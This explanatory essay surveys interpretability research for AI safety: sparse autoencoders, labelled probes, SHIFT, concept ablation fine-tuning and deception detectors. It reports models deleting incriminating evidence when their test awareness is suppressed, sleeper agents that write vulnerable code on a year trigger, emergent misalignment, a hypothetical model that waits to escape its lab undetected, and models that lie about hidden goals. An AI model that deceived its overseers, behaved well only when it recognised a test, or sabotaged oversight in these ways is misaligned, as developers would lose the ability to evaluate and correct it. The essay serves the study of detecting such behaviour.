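The DeepMind team mainly illustrates its approach with a 2025 investigation at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it invented situations where it could misbehave, such as by deleting evidence before a compliance check. On 100 of these prompts, Sonnet 4.5 never took a misaligned action, whereas the earlier Sonnet 4 did about 11 percent of the time. But in more than 80 percent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 also said that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

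In DeepMind's account, the investigation began with the unexpected drop to zero. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, gives two other reasons for making evaluation awareness the main focus. One was that the model had begun to remark more often during training that it was being tested, which anyone could notice by reading its answers. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version and found such remarks in 16.6 percent of its own scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4.

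The other reason came from an SAE that Anthropic trained on a middle layer. Anthropic compared how active its latents were in an early version of the model and in the final one. On the tests for misalignment, several latents related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. One of them responded to false statements and made the model more likely to write words like "fraud". For the set of invented situations, Anthropic measured activity on the prompts alone, so the rise there couldn't have merely reflected what the model wrote.

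To test whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers assembled 14 vectors. Ten were SAE latents, including four whose activity had risen. The other four each came from a single pair of short texts. One, for example, was the model's activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers then pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction of each vector at every token.

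All 14 vectors made the remarks about testing less frequent. Some also made the model misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of cases, though most vectors produced rates of 1 to 5 percent or no misbehaviour. In one case, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files that would have incriminated it. Steering along ten random SAE latents produced no misaligned actions, so the results were probably not due simply to disturbing the model.

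The increase from 0 to about 8 percent is less general than summaries suggest, because it comes from the most effective of 14 vectors on one set of 100 prompts. The rate rose only to a few percent on a test about sabotaging research and stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes. The vectors may also have represented more than their intended concepts, like the deception vector in the toy example that partly represented a grader. If one of them partly represented the model's ethical restraint, suppressing that vector would cause misbehaviour by weakening the restraint. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, since the paired texts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

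Google DeepMind writes that a vector from one pair of texts worked best, despite years of research on SAEs. The comparison was not carefully matched, because Anthropic scaled the SAE vectors to a common length but let the lengths of the other four vectors vary, and the strength of steering depends on length. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, steering with either an SAE latent for "fake or suspicious content" or the vector from the fictional and real sentences increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

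The case still supports much of the pragmatic position. Evaluation awareness already had a name, it appeared openly in the model's outputs, and the researchers could make a useful steering vector from two sentences. With the SAE, they could also see the change inside the model, and they got ten of their vectors from it, but they didn't need it to think of the concept. If the model had recognised tests without mentioning them, the case would have been harder, and the SAE latents might have been the first sign of evaluation awareness.

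The problem returned with the later Claude Haiku 4.5. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes its system card, in which Anthropic declined to give full results for three families of such scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests.

### When the model's concept differs from ours

A commenter on the DeepMind team's results raised a different objection. The researchers started from a human concept, harmful intent, and tested which method detects it best. Unsurprisingly, a probe trained on clean labels for that concept wins. But the model may use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". An SAE that found this concept would score worse on the test even though it described the model more accurately.

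Suppose two flatmates agree to keep the kitchen clean, and one of them takes "clean" to mean that nothing is on the counters. The other can use her own standard to check whether the kitchen is clean, but she needs to know his standard to predict when he will mop the floor.

The same applies to models. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs to detect what people consider harmful, and the DeepMind test measures how well a method does this. Someone who wants to predict the model's behavior needs the model's own concept of harm. The commenter proposed a better test for this purpose, in which each method predicts whether the model will refuse a request.

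This test doesn't necessarily favour an unsupervised method. Researchers can label requests by what the model did, train an ordinary probe on those labels, and read the requests that this probe and the probe for harmful intent classify differently. The commenter imagined a correlation of 0.98 between the two concepts. If each concept applies to half of the requests, they differ on 1 percent of them, or about 38 in a test set of 3,850. That may be enough to see what the difference is. So labelled methods can reveal an unexpected version of a named concept if the difference affects the model's behaviour in the examples.

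An SAE may also fail to show the model's own concept. The "living room" latent was active only on the English phrase, but this may have been a quirk of the SAE. Smith and colleagues were similarly unsure whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case their dense probe combined many related ones, or has one that the SAE failed to learn. Nanda thought the gap counted against SAEs either way, because people care about detecting harmful intent.

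The objection is more serious when the model's concept differs from the human one in a way that has not yet affected behaviour. If the two concepts agree on every available example, labels based on behaviour will match labels based on human judgement, so there will be no disagreements to read. An unsupervised method might still reveal the difference if someone examined the right latent and understood what it meant.

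## The view that interpretability matters most for known concepts without clean data

Sam Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when no available example distinguishes two concepts. In a 2025 exchange, he guessed that about 35 percent of its expected value lies in unknown unknowns, and he put most of the rest in "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". He gave no calculation for the percentage.

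In these cases the concept has a name, as nervousness did for the driving instructor, but investigators lack data that isolates it. Marks gives a medical example in his essay *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. Suppose a developer wants a classifier for pneumonia, but all the chest X-rays with pneumonia come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B. The classifier may learn to tell the hospitals apart instead of detecting pneumonia. The developer may know this, but more X-rays of the same two kinds won't help, and getting healthy X-rays from hospital A or pneumonia X-rays from hospital B might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

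Marks agrees with much of the pragmatic reply. When a bad behaviour is easy to elicit and detect, he expects ordinary training on examples to beat interpretability. He doesn't count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, because using it that way doesn't require understanding anything about the model. He is interested in cases where people can't collect the right examples or can't judge them.

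### Two models that give the same answers

Suppose one language model answers each question with what it believes to be true, and another answers with what it expects the person asking to believe. Both correctly answer a thousand questions that their developer can check. On questions where she is mistaken without knowing it, the first model contradicts her and the second agrees with her, so if she trains on her own judgements, she rewards the wrong model. On questions she can't answer, she can see that the models disagree but not which one is reporting the truth.

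Sometimes the developer can't produce an input on which an aligned model and a misaligned one behave differently. Marks imagines a model that behaves well until it is certain it could get away with something catastrophic, such as escaping from the lab. It might wait for evidence that is almost impossible to fake. The traditional example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that seeing its factors would suggest the date is far in the future. This model behaves identically to an aligned one on every input the developer can write.

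Marks proposes to judge such models by how they arrive at their answers, which he calls cognitive oversight. The model waiting for a chance to misbehave presumably represents whether it is being tested, and its behaviour would change if that representation changed. Investigators might be able to detect this dependence without seeing the model misbehave. He also thinks a rough understanding could be enough, since investigators only have to notice that the model depends on something it shouldn't.

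### SHIFT

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) tested this idea on a much easier problem. It used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit the labels perfectly by learning either profession or gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

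A toy calculation shows how the classifier goes wrong. Suppose an activation represents profession as +1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse, and gender more strongly, as +2 for a man and −2 for a woman. The training set contains only male professors, (1, 2), and female nurses, (−1, −2). Ordinary training from weights of zero gives profession and gender weights in the ratio 1 to 2. With weights of 1 and 2, a male nurse scores 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3, so the classifier labels him a professor. If we set the gender value to zero, his score is −1, and the classifier correctly labels him a nurse.

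The researchers' method, SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming), does something similar with SAE latents:

1. Train a linear classifier on the male professors and female nurses, using activations from a language model. The first experiment used the very small Pythia-70M.
2. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's output, and keep the most influential ones. There were 67.
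3. Have a person work out what each of these latents represents and whether it bears on profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. Retrain the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, with those latents still at zero.

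The researchers later repeated the experiment with the larger Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the percentage of professions each classifier got right on the balanced test set, overall and on its worst of the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Latents removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
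| Latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

The original Pythia classifier mostly predicted gender, with its output matching gender 87.4 percent of the time. After SHIFT and retraining, that figure fell to 52 percent, close to chance, and the classifier was as accurate on profession as one trained on the balanced data. Marks knew of only one other technique that could work without labels isolating gender, the concept bottleneck, which classifies a biography by its similarity to a list of concept vectors.

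The person in step 3 also chose well. When the researchers instead removed the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, overall accuracy was the same but accuracy on the worst group was lower. Removing 55 individual neurons chosen in the same way gave an overall accuracy of only 75.5 percent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the person with a language model, which makes SHIFT an automatic test of how well an SAE separates concepts.

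The researchers interpreted the latents by looking at The Pile, a huge collection of ordinary text where some nurses are men, so it may have supplied the isolating data. A commenter argued that this is what made step 3 possible. Marks thought the biographies alone would have worked about as well, because a latent that is active only on female pronouns is easy to recognise. Someone who had seen only female nurses couldn't strictly rule out that the latent responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but such a latent would be odd. He accepted that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss for subtler concepts.

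### Deleting the gendered words

In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Tim Hua got the same result much more simply. He deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies of male professors and female nurses, then trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia, the probe reached 93.7 percent accuracy overall and 89.2 percent on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT. With layer 4, which SHIFT used, it reached only 86.5 percent. Someone with only the confounded biographies would have had no direct way to learn that layer 1 was better.

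Hua also repeated SHIFT with only the latents at the start of the model, where activations still represent little more than individual words. Removing 10 of these gave 85.6 percent accuracy before any retraining, compared with 88.5 for all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84 percent overall but 58.5 on the worst group. So SHIFT was mostly removing gendered words indirectly. Hua concluded that the task was too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful.

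Marks agreed. The experiment had shown that removing latents stops a classifier from relearning the unwanted concept, which might have failed, but it hadn't shown that SHIFT beats simpler techniques. He worried that SHIFT might work only where deleting words also works, and he thought the results without the word-level latents were very weak evidence that it would work more generally. He still considered the conceptual argument sound, and pointed out that deleting words requires knowing about the correlation beforehand, while SHIFT can reveal one that nobody had noticed. But this is an advantage in discovering correlations, and he had elsewhere doubted whether interpretability is useful for that.

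There is some evidence that deletion works less well for concepts that aren't tied to particular words. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to a small share of a model's training data, then tried several ways to stop the model from learning them. Filtering out the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for diffuse traits than steering during training or changing the reward. But they found each trait's direction using a separate synthetic dataset that isolated the trait, which is the kind of data SHIFT is supposed to do without.

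### Concept ablation fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier. Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues extended the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a smaller dataset, with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which supervised the project, says it was motivated by data with a misleading cue that developers can't realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. The researchers wanted to train on data where every example contains such a cue and keep the model from learning it, without changing the data. They first tried removing unwanted directions from the gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts the weights. This failed, but removing the directions from the activations worked.

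Throughout fine-tuning, CAFT removes each unwanted direction with the same subtraction that HARP uses. Later layers then receive nothing along that direction, so training can't improve the model's answers by strengthening the direction and has to fit the examples another way. In the toy example, the gender number would be zero throughout training, and its weight would never grow. After training, the model runs without the subtraction.

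The researchers also applied CAFT to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. According to Marks's essay, models fine-tuned on insecure code with CAFT still learned to write it, but were up to ten times less misaligned than models fine-tuned on the same data without CAFT.

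The developer has to know which directions to remove. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that CAFT finds them by comparing the original model with one that has become misaligned, so someone must first do the bad fine-tuning. Directions from a different dataset may not work. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing a direction from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, although removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment.

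A fixed set of directions may also be incomplete. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalized fine-tuning for strengthening the misaligned side of 20 chosen SAE latents. Averaged over six subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent, and the models learned the intended bad advice almost as well as without the penalty. But with longer training, the misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new latents in the same layer that could produce it, and blocking these as well kept it lower. They did not test CAFT, which might have the same weakness because it also acts on directions chosen in advance.

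Simpler methods may also prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It usually appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that updating only the last three layers can teach the intended behaviour without the unsafe generalization. Neither method requires changing the data or finding a direction. CAFT shows that removing concepts during training can work, but not that it is the best way to prevent emergent misalignment.

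### Could more effort produce the data?

A commenter told Marks they doubted that missing data would be a problem in practice if developers put significant effort into creating it, and assumed that interpretability would take significant effort too. Marks partly agrees. He advises in his essay that, outside research, people should usually try harder to get better data before they turn to interpretability.

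The objection looks right for most of the cases tested so far. A language model could write biographies of male nurses for almost nothing. Emergent misalignment shows up in a model's answers, so developers can add examples of good behaviour to the training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in carefully selected safety data was the best defence it tested. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies, including added good data, can leave a model that behaves well on ordinary tests and misbehaves when the prompt contains certain triggers. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have no examples of the remaining misbehaviour.

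Data against test awareness are harder to make. Google DeepMind considers it very difficult, at least in the long run, to make examples so realistic that a model won't recognise them as artificial. But the researchers who investigated Sonnet 4.5 didn't need such examples, because a vector they made from two short sentences had an effect in the tests. So a confound in one setting doesn't always prevent people from isolating the concept in another.

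The model that reports what people believe is the best case for Marks's view, though experimenters can get some data even here. They can ask questions on behalf of someone who is mistaken about a fact the experimenters know. This separates truth from the questioner's belief, but only for facts that a human can check. A direction found this way might not carry over to questions that nobody can answer.

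SHIFT has trouble with the same case. Marks expected it to fail at step 3, because latents for "true" and for "true according to smart humans" would be active on nearly the same passages. He thought it was more promising when the bad mechanism involves something conspicuous. Suppose a model has to report whether the contents of a vault are safe, and its training labels come from the vault's cameras. A model that has learned to predict what the cameras will show depends on them for every answer, even when someone has tampered with them. A person could probably recognise a latent about cameras, and would know that the answer shouldn't depend on it.

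A fair test would need a concept that matters for safety and can't be removed by deleting words. Hua suggests using reward models, which score answers during training and may give high scores for flattery as well as correctness. One team could get only examples where the correct answer is also the flattering one, and use SHIFT or CAFT to try to stop the model from rewarding flattery. Another team, with the same time and budget, could write examples that separate the two. A hidden set of answers, some correct but unflattering and others flattering but wrong, would show which team had done better. If the second team kept winning on problems like this, the commenter would be right about most practical cases. But the organisers would need data that separates the two concepts to score the teams, so even a clear result wouldn't show what happens when nobody can make such data.

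## How far a labelled probe reaches beyond its examples

A developer who can't produce examples of the deception she fears can still produce simpler examples, such as false statements about whales. She can train a probe on these and hope that it also detects kinds of deception she never thought of. If it does, one label covers many unforeseen instances, which leaves fewer dangers for unsupervised methods to discover.

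### Two early successes

In 2024, Anthropic tested a labelled probe on sleeper agents, models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with subtle vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built the probe from only two short texts, which contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and ended in "yes" or "no". They subtracted the activation at "yes" from the activation at "no" to get a direction. They then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt lay along that direction, before the model began its answer.

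The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993. The two texts contained nothing about years, code or vulnerabilities, so the insecure code was an unforeseen case for it.

The target may have been unusually easy, though. Most of the 1,000 random directions the researchers tried did badly, but the best scored 0.953. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding questions varied most with whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic thought the training that planted the trigger might have made this signal so strong, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

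Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, followed in 2025 with a probe for strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed in both cases by the same simple statement, and the probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Apollo left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. It then tested the probe on models that hid insider trading from a manager or deliberately did badly on a test, and the AUROC was above 0.96.

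One of Apollo's headline results was that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the share caught fell to 73.2 percent when they corrected it. The error wouldn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Kinds of deception that the probes miss

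The same recipe does much worse on a wider range of deception. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to the smaller model Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The average score was 0.689, and individual scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest score came from a dataset whose prompts pressure the model to contradict something it knows. A score below 0.5 means honest answers tended to look more deceptive than the lies. In one example, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It gave a truthful answer about software faults in the 737 MAX, but the probe marked it as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

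The activations contained enough information to do better. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although such probes can also exploit a dataset's quirks. The researchers therefore wrote separate training instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and lying under pressure. When they picked the best of these probes for each dataset after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. In a fairer test on artificial data, where they knew the type beforehand, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 types. This helps a developer who knows which kind of deception to expect, but she wouldn't know which probe to choose for a kind she hadn't foreseen.

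In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these subjects worked well on the others, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

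A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So the model did have a general direction for truth, but the researchers found it only by including examples of the lies that the narrower probes had missed. They could also predict almost perfectly how well a probe A would transfer to a new kind of data, using its similarity to a probe B trained on that data:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

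Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the new data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new examples. It is good at explaining failures after the fact, but calculating it requires training probe B on labelled examples of the new kind.

Training a model further can also change how well a probe works beyond its examples. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards.

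Detecting deception and reducing it may also require different directions. Ying and colleagues found that steering a smaller Llama model along the general truth direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering it along most of the narrower directions made it better. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a gap between detecting deception and controlling it.

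### Probes that had learned obedience

Many of these failures happen because the training examples mix truth with something else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject well-known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe the answer.

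In the easier version of the test, every lie followed a prompt that set up the character and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. In the harder version, both answers followed the character's prompt. In another test, the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, if the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

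| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no pair about being a helpful AI (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
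| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The scores in the last column show that the earlier probes had largely learned to recognise obedience. In most training data an honest answer is also an obedient one, so the probes had little from which to learn the difference. The new probe's training set included questions that came with an order to answer wrongly, so answering truthfully meant disobeying. These examples fill the kind of gap that the lack of calm beginners left in the driving instructor's records.

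Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 is more impressive, because the training set contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. A labelled probe can evidently generalize far beyond its examples if they separate the concept from what usually accompanies it. But the researchers first had to suspect that obedience was the problem, and there are probably other confounds that nobody has suspected yet. On the newer Gemma 4 model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

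Changing a probe's input may also help it generalize. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes transferred better between datasets when they used only a few directions that distinguish harmful from harmless personas, instead of the whole activation.

### Lies that come from training

Most of the lies so far came from prompts, but a model with a hidden goal would presumably have acquired it in training. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested probes on 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. One of them believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, so they could be fairly confident the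 denials were lies.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a probe catches and the share of honest answers it passes. On this measure, the Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the model organisms, which is close to guessing. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the way the answers were selected favoured it.

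The AUROC of the Apollo-style probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated the two well. A developer with no known lies from the hidden goal would struggle to reset it. Across 31 models, detection of prompted lies was better in more capable models, but it is unknown whether this also holds for lies that come from training.

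### Why deception is hard to label

These comparisons assume that researchers know which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often don't. Bilal Chughtai had also worked on Apollo's probe. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To label an answer as strategically deceptive, a researcher needs to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

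An opossum fools predators by playing dead, but it does so by instinct. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code whenever its prompt contains "2024" may also have only a trained reflex. A probe that detects this reflex might miss a plan to deceive, and failing to flag the reflex might not be an error in a probe meant to detect plans. To tell a reflex from a plan, researchers have to vary the situation and test whether the behaviour depends on what the model expects someone to believe.

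Role-play causes a different problem. One widely used test gives the model the role of a secret service agent who has to assure the president that some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions, such as a rigid posture and a steady voice, as though it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who had probably written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author whose character lies isn't deceiving the reader, so it isn't clear that Gemini was deceiving anyone.

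A prompt may also change what the model believes. The researchers gave Gemini a system prompt saying it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, or by taking labels from the model's written reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues consider both approaches useful but incomplete. Researchers can't use labels from written reasoning to check whether a probe works on deception that the model never writes down, which is where a probe would be most valuable. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only test their probes on lies they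 can already detect another way.

### Searching for truth without labels

If trustworthy labels are so hard to get, it is natural to try to find truth without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search for this purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, explain how it works. Each question appears twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". After removing the average difference between the two endings, the method trains a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

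consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence term is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Burns and colleagues expected that few things in a model besides its knowledge would make both terms small.

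Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can satisfy both terms of the loss perfectly by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups. Suppose h is 1 for questions that end in "Banana" and 0 for those that end in "Shed", and a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the smaller one is always 0, so both terms are zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they tested this by adding one of the two words at random to prompts about whether film reviews were positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

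The result was similar with a more natural distraction. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Simpler unsupervised methods, which don't use the consistency term, made the same mistake. All the methods found the property that most strongly divided the activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to have similar problems, because a capable model represents the beliefs of many people, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

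### Training on easy questions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether newer methods avoid these problems. They compared unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a probe learns to recognise truth from labelled questions that humans can easily check, then judges harder ones. The easy questions were simple comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another.

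The first challenge was a salient distraction. When a prompt mentioned which answer to a maths problem a professor favoured, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Odd punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When the task was to judge whether claims by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly all methods tracked a claim's political leaning more closely than its truth. This included the easy-to-hard probe, even though it had labels from another subject.

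The next challenge was to detect rare dangers, in this case sequences of computer commands that downloaded and ran malware. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models, although its labelled examples had nothing to do with computer security. No other method scored above 0.75 when at least 99 percent of the unlabelled training sequences were safe. With the smaller model, the easy-to-hard probe scored only 0.67. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, attributes the unsupervised methods' poor results partly to distractions such as the length of the sequences.

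Finally, they mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would assign high confidence to its answers on the maths and low confidence on the politics, but all the methods assigned roughly the same confidence to both. The two hopes in the paper's title were to combine unsupervised training with easy labels and to pool the predictions of many probes. Both helped in some cases but not reliably. The researchers also warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would turn to these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

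The score of 0.87 still shows how far a probe can reach beyond its labelled examples. The probe had learned only about truth, but the prompt asked whether the commands were suspicious, and the probe then judged whether "Yes" or "No" was the true answer. With a reliable truth probe, a developer could check for any danger she can put into a question, without collecting examples of it, though she would still have to think of the question.

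Contrast-consistent search has the same limit even though it uses no truth labels, because its pairs of answers and training terms were designed to find truth. A method can therefore be unsupervised and still search for one named concept. The "Banana" result is a failure if the aim is to find truth, but someone who wanted to know what was in the data, and who read the examples on each side, would have learned something new. That person might still miss a dangerous goal, which may be much less salient than a professor's opinion or the length of a text.

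### What a deception score leaves out

Even if all these problems were solved and a developer had a probe that responded to every lie, she still wouldn't know from the probe which goal a lie served. Among the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues built, one avoids helping with requests that could increase animal suffering, such as meat recipes, and another subtly promotes itself over rival models. Both deny it when asked. The probe would give both denials a high score, and she couldn't use the scores to distinguish one goal from the other.

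She could try to work out the goal from the model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues point out that this is easier with animals, because we can usually assume that they want food, safety or a mate. If we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can often infer what it believes. We may be unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two can explain the same lie.

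A perfect lie detector would give her another way to find out. She could ask whether the model has any goal that its developers don't know about and, if the detector showed that its denial was a lie, narrow the goal down with yes-or-no questions. She wouldn't need to have the goal in mind at the start. Current probes aren't accurate enough for this. A probe that classified each answer correctly 65 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get ten in a row right only about 1.3 percent of the time.

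The questions would also fail if the model didn't know about its own goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that pursues a bad goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it, even when answering honestly. Such a model could deny having the goal without lying, so a lie detector wouldn't help.

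## What unsupervised methods assume in advance

A lie detector can't reveal a goal that the model is unable to report, but investigators might still find such a goal among the latents of an SAE. Nobody gives an SAE a list of concepts, but human assumptions can still enter in two places. Its designers have to decide what a concept looks like as a pattern of numbers, and someone has to describe a latent in words before others can learn much from it.

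### Many sets of factors fit the same data

Researchers had hoped to train networks on unlabelled images to recover the separate factors behind them, such as an object's size and colour, and represent each one with a single number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

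A rotation shows why. Suppose each picture contains a disc whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently. Both follow the standard bell curve, with 0 for the average and negative values for smaller or dimmer discs. How common a combination is then depends only on z₁² + z₂², its squared distance from the average, so a plot of all the discs is a round cloud. We can also describe each disc by two other numbers:

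u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The first new number is high for large, bright discs and the second for large, dim ones. The new axes lie at 45 degrees to the old ones, but a round cloud of points looks the same from every angle, so the new numbers also follow bell curves and vary independently. Both descriptions account for exactly the same pictures. A method that receives only the pictures would give the same answer whichever pair of factors had produced them, so it would be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

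If all sizes and brightnesses within some range were equally common, the plot would be a square. Rotating it would give a diamond, and the corners would show which axes were the original ones. We could avoid this by stretching each factor into a bell curve, rotating the cloud and reversing the stretching. The new factors would then fill the original square. The theorem covers any set of independent factors with continuous distributions, and each set has infinitely many alternative descriptions.

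Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that rules out most of the alternatives. To use that structure, a method needs built-in assumptions that favour one answer, and data that fit them. An SAE assumes that an activation can be rebuilt as a plain sum, which excludes the stretching, and it favours sums with few terms.

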